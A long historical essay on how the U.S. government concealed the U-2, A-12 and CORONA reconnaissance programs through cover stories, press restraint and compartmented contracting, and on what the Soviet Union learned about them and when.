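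The damage spread to others who had lent their names or territory. The CIA immediately flew its British U-2 pilots out of Turkey to hide their part in the project. In July the Japanese government, facing press complaints about "spyplanes", asked the United States to remove its U-2s, and the CIA closed the detachment there the next day. NASA's administrator, Keith Glennan, thought his agency should get out of the arrangement as fast as it could, and that summer NASA stopped supporting the cover story. NASA needed other countries' cooperation for its space program and could not have them wondering whether its scientists were spies.

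### Crash stories for the A-12

The CIA at first had no public explanation for the A-12 and tried to keep it secret. In February 1962 Lockheed sent the first one from Burbank to Nevada by road, in a load 35 feet wide and 105 feet long. Crews removed road signs, trimmed trees and leveled some roadside banks to let it through. That June the truck carrying another A-12 hit an oncoming Greyhound bus. The project's managers quickly paid $4,890 for the damage to avoid having to explain in court why the load was so wide.

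The A-12 flew at three times the speed of sound, so air traffic controllers were likely to notice it on radar. Early in 1962 a senior CIA official told Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, about the aircraft and asked for help. Halaby personally briefed his regional chiefs. Controllers were to report unusually fast, high aircraft in writing and say nothing about them on the radio. Because controllers only had to keep quiet, they needed no false explanation that an accident could disprove.

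When an A-12 crashed near Wendover, Utah, on 24 May 1963, the CIA told the press that the aircraft was an F-105, an ordinary Air Force fighter-bomber. Later accounts say that officials at Wendover told two farmers the plane had been carrying atomic weapons, to keep them away from the wreck. The pilot, Kenneth Collins, had ejected in a standard flight suit, so the truck driver who picked him up had no reason to doubt the F-105 story. A U-2 pilot's pressure suit had drawn attention after the emergency landing at Kirtland in 1956, when an air policeman remarked that the pilot looked like a man from Mars.

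Two more A-12s crashed at the Nevada base, in July 1964 and December 1965, and no news of either got out. In the fourth crash, on 5 January 1967, an A-12 ran out of fuel short of the runway and the pilot, Walter Ray, died. The Air Force announced that an SR-71 was missing. This was a more convincing story than the F-105, because the SR-71 was by then publicly acknowledged and closely resembled the A-12.

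### The "A-11"

Officials had argued for more than a year about whether to provide this kind of protection by "surfacing", or publicly revealing, a version of the A-12. The Defense Department raised the idea in late 1962 because it could not publicly explain its growing spending on the Air Force's versions. Its officials also worried about a crash or a sighting, and some journalists already knew that the aircraft existed. Killian and Land objected, and in January 1963 they helped persuade President John Kennedy to wait. This was consistent with their 1956 advice to tell the truth only after a loss.

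Later in 1963, as Congress discussed a supersonic airliner, several presidential advisers complained that the government had given Lockheed a $700 million head start over other companies that might build one. John McCone, who had succeeded Dulles as head of the CIA, took the complaint to Kennedy on 12 November. Kennedy ordered a plan for disclosure and was assassinated ten days later.

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, pressed President Johnson to disclose the aircraft's existence, but McCone still wanted to wait. By February 1964 McCone had changed his mind, because new Soviet radar had ended his hope of flying the A-12 over the Soviet Union undetected and disclosure would therefore do less harm. On 29 February the National Security Council agreed, and the president told a news conference the same day that the United States had an experimental jet, the "A-11", which had flown at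 more than 2,000 miles per hour and above 70,000 feet.

Kelly Johnson wrote the press release and chose the number "A-11" himself, though many people later took it for a slip of the tongue. The A-11 was an earlier Lockheed design without the features that made the A-12 harder for radar to detect, so the name did not reveal them. The public saw a different aircraft, the YF-12A, which was the Air Force's interceptor version. The Air Force rushed two to Edwards Air Force Base in California, where reporters and enthusiasts watched them while the CIA went on testing its faster, higher-flying A-12s in Nevada.

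The president's figures were true but well short of what the aircraft could do. In tests the following year, an A-12 flew at 90,000 feet. The president also did not mention the CIA, the agency's own fleet or the reconnaissance mission. To protect these secrets, officials warned everyone who had known about the program, including Dulles and Bissell, who had retired, that the announcement did not release them from secrecy. Companies that received Lockheed's supersonic technology had to sign the same secrecy agreements as Lockheed.

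The 1964 announcement held up better than the NACA story because it made few claims that an accident could disprove. If an A-12 crashed, people would find a large black aircraft roughly like the one the president had described. The announcement still misled the public, and it left Congress and the newspapers with no way to ask what the CIA was doing with a similar plane.

### What reporters knew

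Reporters had known about the U-2's real work for years. Hackes started checking on it in the fall of 1957. When he looked up the Air Force's other "utility" aircraft, he found ordinary light planes, including one Eisenhower used for weekend trips to Gettysburg. The U-2 was a high-altitude research plane, so the harmless label made him more curious.

Hackes kept digging until a source told him the whole story, including the aircraft's altitude and speed, how many there were, what they were finding over Russia and how the weather cover story worked. Once he had been told, he had no hope of using it. The source warned him that if any of the story appeared and was traced to him, the government would deny it strongly and he might no longer be welcome at the Pentagon. When Hackes found another reporter who knew, they compared notes cautiously and then destroyed them. He opened his 1962 talk by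 saying that a secret worth having was worth keeping, so he seems to have agreed with keeping quiet as well as feared the consequences of publishing.

According to NBC, other reporters learned parts of the story over the next three years, and a few articles appeared, none of them fully correct. *Model Airplane News* described the U-2 in March 1958 and mentioned a rumor that it was crossing the Iron Curtain to take photographs. James Reston of the *New York Times* later wrote that he had known about the flights over the Soviet Union for more than a year before Powers's capture, and that his paper had not reported them.

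The aviation press also had to decide whether to publish what it knew about the A-12. In September 1963 the editor of *Aviation Week* told the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency that he had solid information about a successor to the U-2, but promised not to print it as long as nobody else did. In diary notes from that month, published by Richelson, McCone predicted that the program was "going to blow sooner or later" and asked his aides to study the problem. The government announced the "A-11" five months later.

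Editors became much less cooperative once a cover story had failed. In its 16 May 1960 issue, Aviation Week (1960) complained of "the welter of official lies pouring from Moscow and Washington". Its own account was also wrong. Aviation Week's *Soviets Exploit U-2, Boasts Of Strength* later acknowledged that the magazine's editor-in-chief, Robert Hotz, had called Khrushchev a liar for claiming a missile hit and insisted that Powers's engine had failed. Hotz may not have been repeating a deliberate lie, since two weeks later Dulles privately told senators that he also doubted a missile had hit the U-2 at its normal height.

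### Lockheed's discipline or the editors' consent

Lockheed and the other contractors deserve credit for keeping the U-2 secret before May 1956, when nothing about it had been published and few reporters had any reason to look. They also protected details of its performance. Dulles told the senators in 1960 that the aircraft's existence was well known but that its altitude and range had never come out. Hackes did learn them, but apparently from someone in or close to the Pentagon, not from Lockheed.

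From the fall of 1957, keeping the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union secret depended on editors and reporters holding back what they knew. The best evidence comes from the first two weeks of May 1960, when newspapers stopped holding back even though Lockheed's security had not changed. On 12 May, according to a summary by the Eisenhower Foundation, a *Washington Post* column described how officials had put the weather story together and disclosed another intelligence secret, that American stations had listened by radio to Soviet pilots as they chased Powers.

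The two kinds of restraint also supported each other. Because contractors gave so little away, only a handful of reporters had the full story, few enough to check with one another and agree to wait. The government's threat to cut off access worked on Hackes because he covered the Pentagon every day. It would have had less effect on a writer for a hobby magazine, who did not need the Pentagon's goodwill but also could not confirm the rumor.

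### The case against the lie

The strongest objection to the cover story is that it left American voters knowing less about the flights than Soviet air defense officers did. Dulles told the senators that the Soviet government had known a good deal about the flights for four years and had hidden them from its own public. In January 1960 Dulles, the Secretary of Defense and the Air Force chief of staff each gave the Senate a different number of deployed Soviet missiles. The CIA's figure drew on U-2 photographs, but Dulles could not say so and faced very sharp questioning. Senators were debating whether the country was falling dangerously behind but could not weigh the best evidence.

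Lying also did more damage than silence would have. If the government had declined to comment on 3 May, Khrushchev could still have produced Powers, but he could not have caught NASA and the State Department in a string of false statements. Eisenhower had understood in February that he risked losing his reputation for honesty. The lie also hurt people who had not agreed to it, such as NASA's press chief, who had given reporters false information in good faith.

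Defenders of the weather story can point to four years in which it was useful, whether or not anyone believed it. It gave Khrushchev a way to ignore flights he could not stop, and gave allied governments something to tell their citizens about the strange aircraft on their runways. An open admission in 1956 would have made it harder for either to stay quiet. But this argument only supports telling the story while the aircraft were returning safely. Killian and Land had asked Bissell to give it up only once the Soviets had the wreckage of an aircraft, and to do so that same day.

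## Making a known project secret: CORONA in 1958

The U-2 was secret from the start, and Bissell's staff had to explain it only when outsiders began to see it. But CORONA came out of WS-117L, an Air Force satellite program that several companies had competed for and the press had written about. In early 1958 a few officials in Washington decided to hide one part of that program, a photographic satellite launched on a Thor missile, from most of the people who already knew about it.

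Officials could not make engineers forget CORONA, so they tried to convince them that the project had ended and to keep them from learning anything new about it.

### What people already knew

RAND had studied satellites for eight years when it issued its main report, Project FEED BACK, in March 1954. The report dealt mostly with reconnaissance, included simulated satellite pictures and listed everyone who had taken part. The CIA's history of CORONA's management calls the list an impressive cross-section of American industry and consulting firms. The Air Force classified the program that followed as Secret, and many people in the aircraft industry held Secret clearances.

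Lockheed called its part of the Air Force's reconnaissance satellite program Project 97 and received little money for it. Few outsiders cared about the program until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. That same month *Aviation Week* described the Air Force's satellite under its code name, Pied Piper. A Senate subcommittee began investigating the American "missile lag", and people argued in public over whether civilians or the military should run the space program. By the end of 1957 an interested reader could know that the Air Force was developing a reconnaissance satellite and that Lockheed was the contractor.

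The alarm over Sputnik also gave officials a reason to hurry. On 24 October 1957 a board that advised Eisenhower on intelligence reviewed possible replacements for the U-2. Neither WS-117L nor the A-12 seemed likely to be ready before the spring of 1959, and by then the U-2 would probably no longer be able to fly safely over the Soviet Union. The board urged the president to find an interim system. Killian, who became Eisenhower's science adviser in November, took up the problem with Land. They had seen Bissell and Ritland run the U-2 project together, and the idea emerged of putting the same two men in charge of a satellite project.

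### Sixty days

By early 1958 Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile program, supported a plan for the Defense Department to openly cancel the Thor-boosted satellite and for Bissell and Ritland to restart it in secret. The Air Force would carry on with the rest of WS-117L.

| Date in 1958 | Step | Days after cancellation |
|---|---|---|
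| 28 February | ARPA's director orders the Air Force to cancel the Thor-boosted reconnaissance satellite | 0 |
| 15 March | The Air Force cuts off the old contract | 15 |
| 24–26 March | Bissell and Ritland meet Lockheed's representatives at a motel in San Mateo, California | 24–26 |
| 16 April | Eisenhower approves Bissell's written plan | 47 |
| 25 April | Date of Lockheed's statement of work | 56 |
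| 29 April | Lockheed accepts the covert contract | 60 |

ARPA was three weeks old when its director, Roy Johnson, sent the order to the Secretary of the Air Force. The timing probably made the cancellation more believable, since a new agency that had just taken charge of military space work could be expected to cancel something. Johnson also authorized the Air Force to use Thor rockets for test flights of the vehicle Lockheed was developing under WS-117L. Some of those flights would bring back biological specimens to prepare for sending people into space. Officially, the program therefore still included the rocket, the satellite and a returning capsule, but not the camera.

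According to the CIA, these provisions became the basis of CORONA's original *classified* cover story. The word "classified" suggests that Bissell's staff had two audiences in mind. Cleared officers and contractors who had followed WS-117L would see secret papers, so those papers had to contain the false account too. The public didn't need a cover story yet, because nothing would be launched for months.

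Letting the rest of WS-117L continue also helped avoid questions. If the Air Force had dropped satellite reconnaissance altogether a few months after Sputnik, reporters and senators would have wanted to know why. Instead, the Air Force could truthfully tell anyone who asked about spy satellites that it was still working on them.

The San Mateo meeting took place at the Flamingo Motel, presumably because people at Lockheed's own offices thought the project was over. James Plummer, who managed the program for Lockheed, led the company's side. The group agreed to recover the film itself instead of sending the pictures down by radio, to have General Electric develop the capsule as a subcontractor, and to launch from Cooke Air Force Base, later renamed Vandenberg. They planned to buy ten vehicles, with an option on three more. The companies were to produce the parts by 1 July and then spend 19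 weeks on assembly and testing, which would have put the first launch around 11 November 1958, but they missed that date by about ten weeks.

The meeting also discussed the companies that had lost their contracts in the cancellation. Bissell's side agreed that the companies urgently needed new ones, and talks with the suppliers were to begin the following week. Eisenhower had backed the general idea in February, but Bissell's project outline reached him only on 16 April, through General Goodpaster. Goodpaster telephoned Bissell later that day to say it was approved.

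Sixty days was fast, and much of the speed came from earlier work. Lockheed had been designing the satellite since 1956, Bissell's staff knew how to write a covert contract, and Ritland already worked in the Air Force division that would supply the rockets. The sixty days also covered only the paperwork. On 29 April the project had a contract and a story for people with clearances, but the government did not announce the public one until December.

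### What Lockheed told its own people

Uncleared employees heard the same explanation as everybody else, that Washington had canceled the photographic satellite and Lockheed would go on building and testing the Agena. Little changed for most of them, because the Agena stayed at Lockheed's Sunnyvale plant and needed the same engineers whatever it carried.

The people working on the camera section moved to the closed Hiller plant. Plummer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the core payload group had about 30 people. Lockheed's workforce on CORONA eventually reached about 300, and each subcontractor assigned roughly 50. Most of these workers knew only their own part of the project.

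The division of labor extended the cover story to workers inside the factory. Sunnyvale openly handled the capsule for animals, which Lockheed was glad to publicize. Its workshops also made the metal structures for the camera section, which looked much like those for the animal flights. Lockheed then diverted the camera versions to the closed plant, where cleared workers added camera mounts and the doors that protected the lens during launch and then blew off. This account comes from the CIA's volume on system integration. A Sunnyvale metalworker who wondered about the shape of a spy satellite part could therefore explain it by the animal flights.

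The Agena's timer was an ordinary part, but it made secrecy harder. It controlled the satellite in orbit by following commands punched into a tape, and anyone who could read the tape would have seen that the satellite's operations were unusual. For a period, Lockheed prepared the timer for launch at the closed plant, while the rest of the Agena stayed in Sunnyvale.

Plummer's team sometimes needed help from Lockheed engineers who were not in on the secret, and could ask them about a problem as long as they did not mention the mission. Getting help with the satellite's temperature was especially difficult. Engineers could control it only by choosing coatings for the outside, and the right coating depended on the equipment inside. "That was hard, because we couldn't tell them what was inside the shell," Plummer said. The team usually had about a week to solve such a problem.

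It is impossible to say how many of the old project's engineers believed it had really been cancelled. Some must have noticed that colleagues had left for an obscure new department soon after the project ended, and that the same rocket was still going to launch the same vehicle. But the program was classified, so those who guessed could not discuss it freely, and their silence is not evidence that they were fooled. Bissell's staff needed the engineers only to keep quiet and learn nothing more.

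### Why the story had mice in it

The Defense Department announced Discoverer in December 1958 as a series of experimental satellites. An Air Force squadron formed in August 1958 was practicing over the Pacific, trying to catch parachuting capsules with hooks hung below cargo planes. It failed in 25 of its first 74 practice drops, according to Steury (2007), in *A Tribute to the People of the Air Force Satellite Control Facility*, a pamphlet for the NRO. The public would see or hear about the recoveries as well as the launches, so any cover story had to explain why the Air Force was going to such trouble to get something back from orbit. Biology suited CORONA well because living animals, like exposed film, had to be brought back, while a weather satellite could send its measurements down by radio.

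The cover story was less convincing to anyone who had worked on the camera-carrying balloons of 1956. The Air Force had developed the method of catching payloads in midair for those balloons, and CORONA used their recovery equipment, which had been in storage.

Discoverer included some real science, which Air Force laboratories supported. The planners first intended to send up rhesus monkeys, but they chose mice after the Indian government objected that monkeys are sacred in India. On 3 June 1959 the third Discoverer took off with four mice aboard, but the Agena failed to put them into orbit.

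When the first Discoverer flew on 28 February 1959, exactly a year after the cancellation, the Air Force announced a new series of spacecraft that would stay steady on all three axes in orbit and could eject a capsule and return it to Earth. This was true, and a reader could accept it without realizing that the steady platform was for a camera and the capsule was for film. The announcement left an opponent very little to disprove, unlike NASA's cover story for the U-2, in which a weather pilot had run short of oxygen over Turkey.

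During the first launch attempt, on 21 January 1959, small rockets on the Agena fired while it was still on the pad. The launch numbering concealed this embarrassing failure, and according to the CIA's history, the program deleted the records of the attempt long ago.

### Who paid for the mice

Everyone involved needed the cover story, but nobody had a budget for it. A satellite that carried mice to support the story used a Thor and an Agena that might have carried a camera. Bissell wanted the photographs and had no use for the animals, while ARPA and the Air Force had other satellites to pay for. These competing priorities led to the disputes of 1958 over the biological flights.

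The cover story became less convincing as the program grew. Experiments on a few mice were a plausible reason for a few launches. But by the thirteenth launch, the public could see that this was one of the busiest satellite programs in the world, and although its stated purpose was biological research, it had produced almost none.

Cover flights cost the Air Force less when another program also had a use for the vehicle. In December 1960 and February 1961, two Discoverers carried infrared sensors instead of cameras to collect data for a satellite that would detect missile launches. These flights also helped make the series look like a general test program.

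### Questions from people who understood satellites

A scientific program attracts scientists, who ask for data, publish their results, and want to know about the instruments, the orbit and whether there is room for another experiment. CORONA's satellites flew only about 100 nautical miles up, in orbits that crossed the poles. This path suited photographing the whole of the Soviet Union, since the Earth turns beneath the satellite and brings new territory into view, but it hardly mattered for an experiment on whether mice can survive weightlessness. Anyone who thought about the choice of orbit for long might have looked for another reason for it.

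Plummer had to answer such questions in person. When reporters pressed him for details, he often declined to comment because he did not want to lie. The worst occasion was a briefing for a senior Army research official who had no access to CORONA and asked many questions about Discoverer, which Plummer dodged. The official was a friend of Plummer's boss and telephoned him afterward to ask, "Who is this idiot you sent to Washington?"

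Both men were on the government's side, and the official presumably held a high clearance. The cover story was weak because of its subject. Few people in 1956 could question NACA closely about high-altitude weather, but by 1959 many people in government and industry were experts in satellites or wanted to be. Lockheed's program manager looked incompetent because he could not give the sort of answer an expert expects.

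The article concludes that the deception "worked well in some respects" because managers could acknowledge some things and deny others. Plummer could talk about the Agena, the launches and the capsule, so he did not have to refuse every question, but the false parts of the story caused embarrassment.

### Two capsules in August 1960

The cover story got its strongest support in August 1960, when the Navy recovered a capsule from the Pacific on the 11th. The capsule carried instruments and an American flag but no camera or film, so the government could show it to anybody. Officials presented it to Eisenhower, and it became famous as the first object recovered from orbit.

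The next capsule, a week later, held the first film. The Steury pamphlet reproduces a front page of *The New York Times* that reports a capsule recovery beside the ten-year sentence a Soviet court gave Francis Gary Powers. Steury connects the page with the first capsule, but that one landed in the sea, and the headline describes a capsule that an aircraft caught in midair. The newspaper was almost certainly reporting the second capsule. If so, its editors reported the end of one spy program next to the first success of its replacement, which they took for a scientific achievement.

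People inside the program grew more nervous once real film arrived. Eisenhower saw the photographs and ordered everyone to keep the results secret, so that the Soviet Union would not object to the satellites. Plummer's colleagues passed the order down, and by the time it reached the workers it had become an order to destroy the capsule. The workers beat it to pieces and threw it away. Because they were used to orders that came without reasons, they had no way to check one that made no sense.

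### From a false story to no story

Kennedy's officials began cutting back on what the Air Force said about its satellites in 1961. On 23 March 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, put all military space programs under secrecy with Defense Department Directive 5200.13. He also stopped advance announcements of launches and ended the public use of names such as Discoverer. After a launch the Air Force would confirm little beyond the date and the type of rocket. The thirty-eighth and last satellite to carry the Discoverer name had gone up on 27 February. Inside the program, CORONA had also had Air Force numbers: 162, later 241, and finally 846.

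The reasoning behind the directive is that if the Air Force announces its navigation and weather satellites but not its spy satellites, observers can identify the spy satellites by the missing announcements. Announcing none of them removes that clue, but only if there are enough other launches to hide the spy satellites among. In 1958 the United States had barely begun launching satellites, and a secret rocket from California would have stood out at once.

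Blanket secrecy removed most of the problems Discoverer had caused. Officials no longer had to buy and fly mice, or mislead civilian scientists, who had been among the people most likely to be hurt when a false scientific program came to light. With no cover story, an accident could not expose a lie. Plummer's successors could refuse to answer a question without seeming foolish, because every other manager of a military satellite refused too.

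But a government that stops explaining its satellites shows that it has something to hide, and after the Soviets shot down Powers's U-2 in 1960, most people could guess what. This would have been a serious drawback in 1958, when Eisenhower wanted to avoid provoking a Soviet protest before the satellites had even worked. The Discoverer cover story let Moscow accept them as peaceful. By 1962 CORONA had been returning pictures for a year and a half, and suspicion was less of a risk. The secrecy also covered many programs that did not need it, so the public and much of Congress lost information about them.

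Silence also failed when a capsule landed in another country. In 1964 farm workers in Venezuela found a CORONA capsule near the Colombian border, far from the recovery planes. Refusing to comment would have done little to satisfy a foreign government that had the capsule, so American officials passed it off as a space experiment that had gone astray. The explanation closely resembled the Discoverer cover story, which they had given up two years earlier.

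### Which facts could go back into hiding

| Fact | Who knew it before March 1958 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The Air Force wanted a reconnaissance satellite | The press and industry | Stayed public, through the rest of WS-117L |
| Lockheed was building the vehicle | The press and industry | Stayed public |
| A photographic version would fly on a Thor | Contractors and officials | Officially canceled; an unknown number of people may have doubted it |
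| Rockets were launching, and capsules were returning | Nobody, since it had not happened | Visible from 1959, under a false explanation until 1962 |
| The CIA ran the project | The few people who had planned it | Kept from the public until long afterward |
| The camera, its resolution and the pictures | Nobody, since they did not exist | Kept from the public until 1995 |

None of the facts in the first three rows became truly secret again. Bissell's staff left the first two alone and covered the third with a false statement that people were free to disbelieve. The facts they did protect were almost all new. CORONA often gets credit for making a known project secret, but protecting mostly new facts is a much smaller achievement.

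Shortly after the San Mateo meeting, Itek offered a more advanced camera than the one the project had planned to use, with a 24-inch focal length lens and a mounting that stayed steady relative to the horizon. The company expected it to show objects 20 feet across. The project adopted it, which luckily meant that people who had known the canceled satellite in detail now knew an outdated design. If the old camera had been finished and tested before the cancellation, a hundred engineers in several companies could have described the camera CORONA used.

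The United States could not hide its satellites' orbits, because a satellite passes over every country beneath its path and people there can follow it with radios, telescopes or radar. In 1962, while Gilpatric was silencing the Air Force, the United States began reporting the orbits to the United Nations, without saying which satellites took photographs. The Royal Aircraft Establishment in Britain published tables of satellites and their orbits.

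Lockheed could not have managed even this partial concealment by itself. It could reassign its engineers and tell them to keep quiet, but the cancellation was credible because a Pentagon agency ordered it and the Air Force really did stop paying. The concealment also needed a genuine military program to keep drawing the public's attention, which a private firm could not provide. An engineer who left Lockheed in February 1958 could still have told a friend that the Air Force meant to put a camera on a Thor, but could not have described the camera that flew, because Lockheed had not yet hired Itek.

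## What the Soviet Union learned, and when

Gilpatric's directive could not hide CORONA's orbit, but the United States wanted to keep more than the orbit from Moscow. Four things about a system like CORONA can be kept secret: that it exists, what it is for, how well it performs and how to build it.

One part of a secret project can become known while the rest stays hidden. Anyone near Vandenberg could watch a Discoverer launch without learning that the rocket carried a camera. The Air Force's wish for a reconnaissance satellite was public more than a year before one flew. President Johnson's "A-11" announcement revealed an aircraft but understated its performance. A country can also learn how to build a machine without knowing where or when its owner uses it.

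Detection means learning that a system exists or is in use, and compromise means obtaining its design, its performance figures or the machine itself. The two overlap slightly, because radar operators can measure an aircraft's height and speed, though not its range or the sharpness of its photographs. Detection of the U-2 brought Eisenhower diplomatic protests, whereas Soviet missile designers might have learned from a compromise how high their missiles had to reach.

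### What the planners expected of Soviet radar

Eisenhower approved flights over the Soviet Union partly because the CIA had told him that Soviet radar would probably miss them. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, the agency based this on a 1952 study of Soviet radars from the Second World War and on 1955 tests against American radars. Nobody on the project knew that Soviet radars were better than American ones at finding high-altitude targets.

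The Air Force's camera balloons had provided newer evidence early in 1956. By luck, a steel bar on each balloon resonated when a common type of Soviet radar struck it. American and NATO stations could therefore locate radars they had not known about, and they recorded how accurately Soviet crews followed the balloons. But the balloons drifted at an average of 45,800 feet, so they were a poor guide to how well the crews could track an aircraft at 70,000 feet.

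On 28 May 1956 the CIA's scientific intelligence office estimated that Soviet radar could detect a U-2 at 20 to 150 miles. It advised the agency to assume detection and doubted only that Soviet crews could track the aircraft consistently. Bissell and his colleagues had this study three weeks before the first mission but still believed that the Soviets might pick up only vague indications.

### The flights of July 1956

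The first mission, over Poland and East Germany on 20 June, showed that the analysts were right about detection. East European radar crews saw the aircraft but put its height at only 42,000 feet. Eisenhower wanted to know at once whether anyone had tracked it, and ordered that the flights stop at the first evidence of tracking.

U-2s flew over Leningrad on 4 July and Moscow on 5 July. By the next day, the CIA had reports that the Soviets had detected both aircraft and tried to intercept them but had repeatedly lost track of them. Soviet coverage was weakest around the two cities, and the Soviets did not realize that the U-2s had flown over them. Photointerpreters found tiny MiG fighters on the film, far below the camera, some climbing and others tumbling back toward the ground.

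Three more flights followed before the Soviet government protested on 10 July. In its note, it described the routes of the first two flights and called them intentional and "conducted for the purposes of intelligence". But it blamed a twin-engine US Air Force medium bomber and did not mention Moscow or Leningrad. Poland protested on 16 July and Czechoslovakia on 21 July.

Within six days of the first flight, Soviet officials had worked out what the flights were for, but they apparently knew very little about the aircraft. NACA had announced the U-2 two months earlier, but they seem not to have connected the weather plane with the intruder. They could have known more than they wrote, since a government has no reason to show an opponent how good its radar is. The omission of the two cities is better evidence of ignorance, because it matches what the CIA had learned separately about the gaps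 in Soviet tracking.

Pedlow and Welzenbach suggest that the Soviets assumed the U-2 was a Canberra, a British-designed twin-engine bomber of the kind the Royal Air Force supposedly sent over Kapustin Yar in 1953. Chris Pocock, in the notes that Richelson published, calls the story of that flight mythology. The Soviets could have made the mistake even if the flight never happened, since a twin-engine bomber was a natural guess for anyone who had never seen a U-2.

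Washington replied on 19 July that no American "military planes" had crossed the Soviet Union on those days, which was true only because the pilots were civilians. The same day, Eisenhower told Dulles that he had lost enthusiasm for the flights. He said he could live with Soviet protests but did not want Americans to lose confidence in their government.

### Hiding the aircraft from radar

Bissell feared for the program and in August 1956 asked Land's group to help make the U-2 harder to detect. Edward Purcell, a Harvard physicist, supplied the theory. To trap or weaken radar pulses, Lockheed's mechanics used poles to string wire with magnetic beads around some aircraft. They covered others with plastic panels containing a printed circuit. Lockheed's employees called the modified aircraft "dirty birds". On 6 May 1957 Bissell told Eisenhower that most of their flights would go undetected,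 which helped persuade the president to allow more flights.

The devices did not work well enough. The panels absorbed only a narrow band of radar frequencies, and the wire reduced the aircraft's altitude by 1,500 feet. In April 1957 the panels made an engine overheat and fail during a test over Nevada. Robert Sieker, a Lockheed test pilot, bailed out, but the aircraft's tail struck and killed him. The search for the wreck took four days and attracted reporters, and on 12 April the *Chicago Daily Tribune* ran a headline about the U-2 with the words "Super Snooper", which strongly hinted at the aircraft's purpose.

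In September 1957, Soviet radar tracked a U-2 fitted with devices meant to hide it from radar over the Kamchatka Peninsula, and five fighters trailed it. On 1 March 1958, another U-2 with the devices crossed the Soviet Far East. Moscow protested four days later and in April sent a detailed account of the flight. The CIA gave up on the devices, and Eisenhower stopped the overflights for sixteen months.

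Soviet officers were also learning about the U-2 in other ways. After the CIA moved its German detachment to the airfield at Giebelstadt in October 1956, its staff noticed a long black limousine from a Soviet-bloc country parked at the end of the runway whenever a U-2 took off. From late 1957, Soviet fighter pilots practiced against a new long-winged Yakovlev that could reach 69,000 feet. They learned to dive for speed and then zoom upward, and some briefly reached the U-2's height, though out of control. These exercises suggest that the Soviets had by then corrected their early mistake about the U-2's altitude.

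### Moscow's silence

American officials mistakenly judged what the Soviets knew partly by whether they protested. In April 1957 Bissell pointed out that the Soviets had detected four U-2 flights over border regions without complaining. He used this to argue for more flights, but it also showed that the Soviets could detect a flight and not protest.

British pilots flew two missions over the Soviet Union in December 1959 and February 1960. According to Pocock's notes, the lack of protest encouraged Eisenhower. The Soviets did not protest an American flight on 9 April either. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, later said the silence was "virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie".

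On 14 March a senior CIA officer on the project warned Bissell against a proposed route from Greenland. He thought the Soviets would almost certainly detect the aircraft on entry and track it accurately, which would give them time to alert their missile sites. Pedlow and Welzenbach believe he should have been just as worried about the route Powers took. On 1 May Soviet radar detected Powers when he was still 15 miles from the border. The Soviets cleared civilian aircraft from much of their airspace, sent up as many as 13 fighters and finally fired three missiles near Sverdlovsk, one of which destroyed a Soviet fighter.

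### What the wreckage gave away

Until then the Soviets had detected the U-2 many times but, as far as anyone can show, had not compromised it. Now they had most of an aircraft, and within days they identified and displayed much of its equipment, including the camera, a set that recorded Soviet radar signals and, according to Pocock's notes, a device for countering the radar in Soviet fighters. The pilot could also answer questions about range and procedure.

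The Soviet government ordered the aircraft designer Georgy Beriev to copy the U-2 from the wreckage. His engineers began one prototype but never finished it. The Soviet Union had just proved that its missiles could reach such an aircraft, so the design was far less useful than it would have been in 1956, when Soviet officers were still unsure what they were chasing.

Moscow also learned what the U-2's camera could photograph. The photographs had already embarrassed Soviet leaders who boasted of their strength. In the CIA's *The U-2 Program*, a Russian officer acknowledges that U-2 photographs showed the Soviet capacity to produce strategic bombers was modest by American standards.

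### Did a spy obtain the design earlier?

Some writers believe that the U-2 was compromised well before it crashed. They rely mainly on Pyotr Popov, an officer in the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. According to a CIA history, he offered his services by letter in Vienna and worked for the agency from New Year's Day 1953 until November 1958. In April 1958 he supposedly told his CIA case officer, George Kisevalter, that a senior KGB official had boasted of having "full technical details" of the U-2. Bissell reportedly concluded that the project had a leak. The British writer Nigel West tells the story in a 2007 dictionary of Cold War counterintelligence.

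The CIA considered Popov one of its most productive Soviet agents, and he made the report while he was still free. But he was repeating a boast by a man from a rival service. Popov had apparently seen no drawings, and it is unclear from the story which details the KGB had. *Model Airplane News* had described the U-2 in March 1958, one month earlier, so the boast could have been based on published information.

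The KGB may also have suspected Popov by then. Historians disagree about how it caught him, but some date its suspicions to 1957 or earlier. In that case, an officer could have planted the boast to frighten the CIA into grounding its aircraft. No document supports this, and it would have been risky to use a spy this way while the KGB was still watching him. After Popov's arrest, the CIA had reason to doubt everything he had passed on. He smuggled out a message that he had been under KGB control since February 1959, and CIA officers suspected that even this was a hoax.

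What the Soviets did is better evidence than the boast. In 1958 their fighters still could not reach the U-2, and Beriev's engineers started their copy only after the wreckage arrived. If the KGB already had full drawings, it either kept them from the people who needed them most or found them of little use. A smaller leak is possible, and it need not have come from Lockheed, because mechanics, Air Force officers and engine suppliers all knew useful things about the aircraft.

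A second claim comes from Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who spied for the United States. According to an FBI memorandum quoted in Simpich (2010), an article about Lee Harvey Oswald, Polyakov told the bureau that Jack Dunlap had given the Soviets the information they needed to shoot Powers down. Dunlap worked at the NSA, the government's eavesdropping agency, and sold documents to the Soviet Union.

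This claim is weaker than Popov's. Most accounts have Dunlap first approaching the Soviets in mid-1960, after they had shot Powers down. They had already tracked U-2s for four years without his help, but had lacked a missile that could reach one. Polyakov was probably repeating office talk, in which successful agents tend to get credit for more than they did. Even if Dunlap did help, he was a government employee, so the loss would not reflect on the contractors.

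### The A-12

The A-12 never flew over the Soviet Union, so Soviet radar crews had no chance to learn about it as they had about the U-2. Soviet satellites might have photographed it, however. According to Steury, the first operational Soviet photographic satellite, Zenit, went into orbit on 28 July 1962, three months after the A-12's first flight. Workers at Groom Lake moved the aircraft under cover when a satellite was due overhead.

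Veterans of the base have said that the CIA learned of a Soviet drawing of the A-12. By their account, they blamed satellites that could detect the cool patch the aircraft's shadow left on the hot ground, and workers supposedly set out cardboard shapes to cast false shadows. The drawing may have existed, but the satellite explanation is doubtful because early Soviet reconnaissance satellites used ordinary photographic film, which does not record heat. Moscow could have learned the rough shape from a person near the base, or from photographs of the YF-12A after February 1964.

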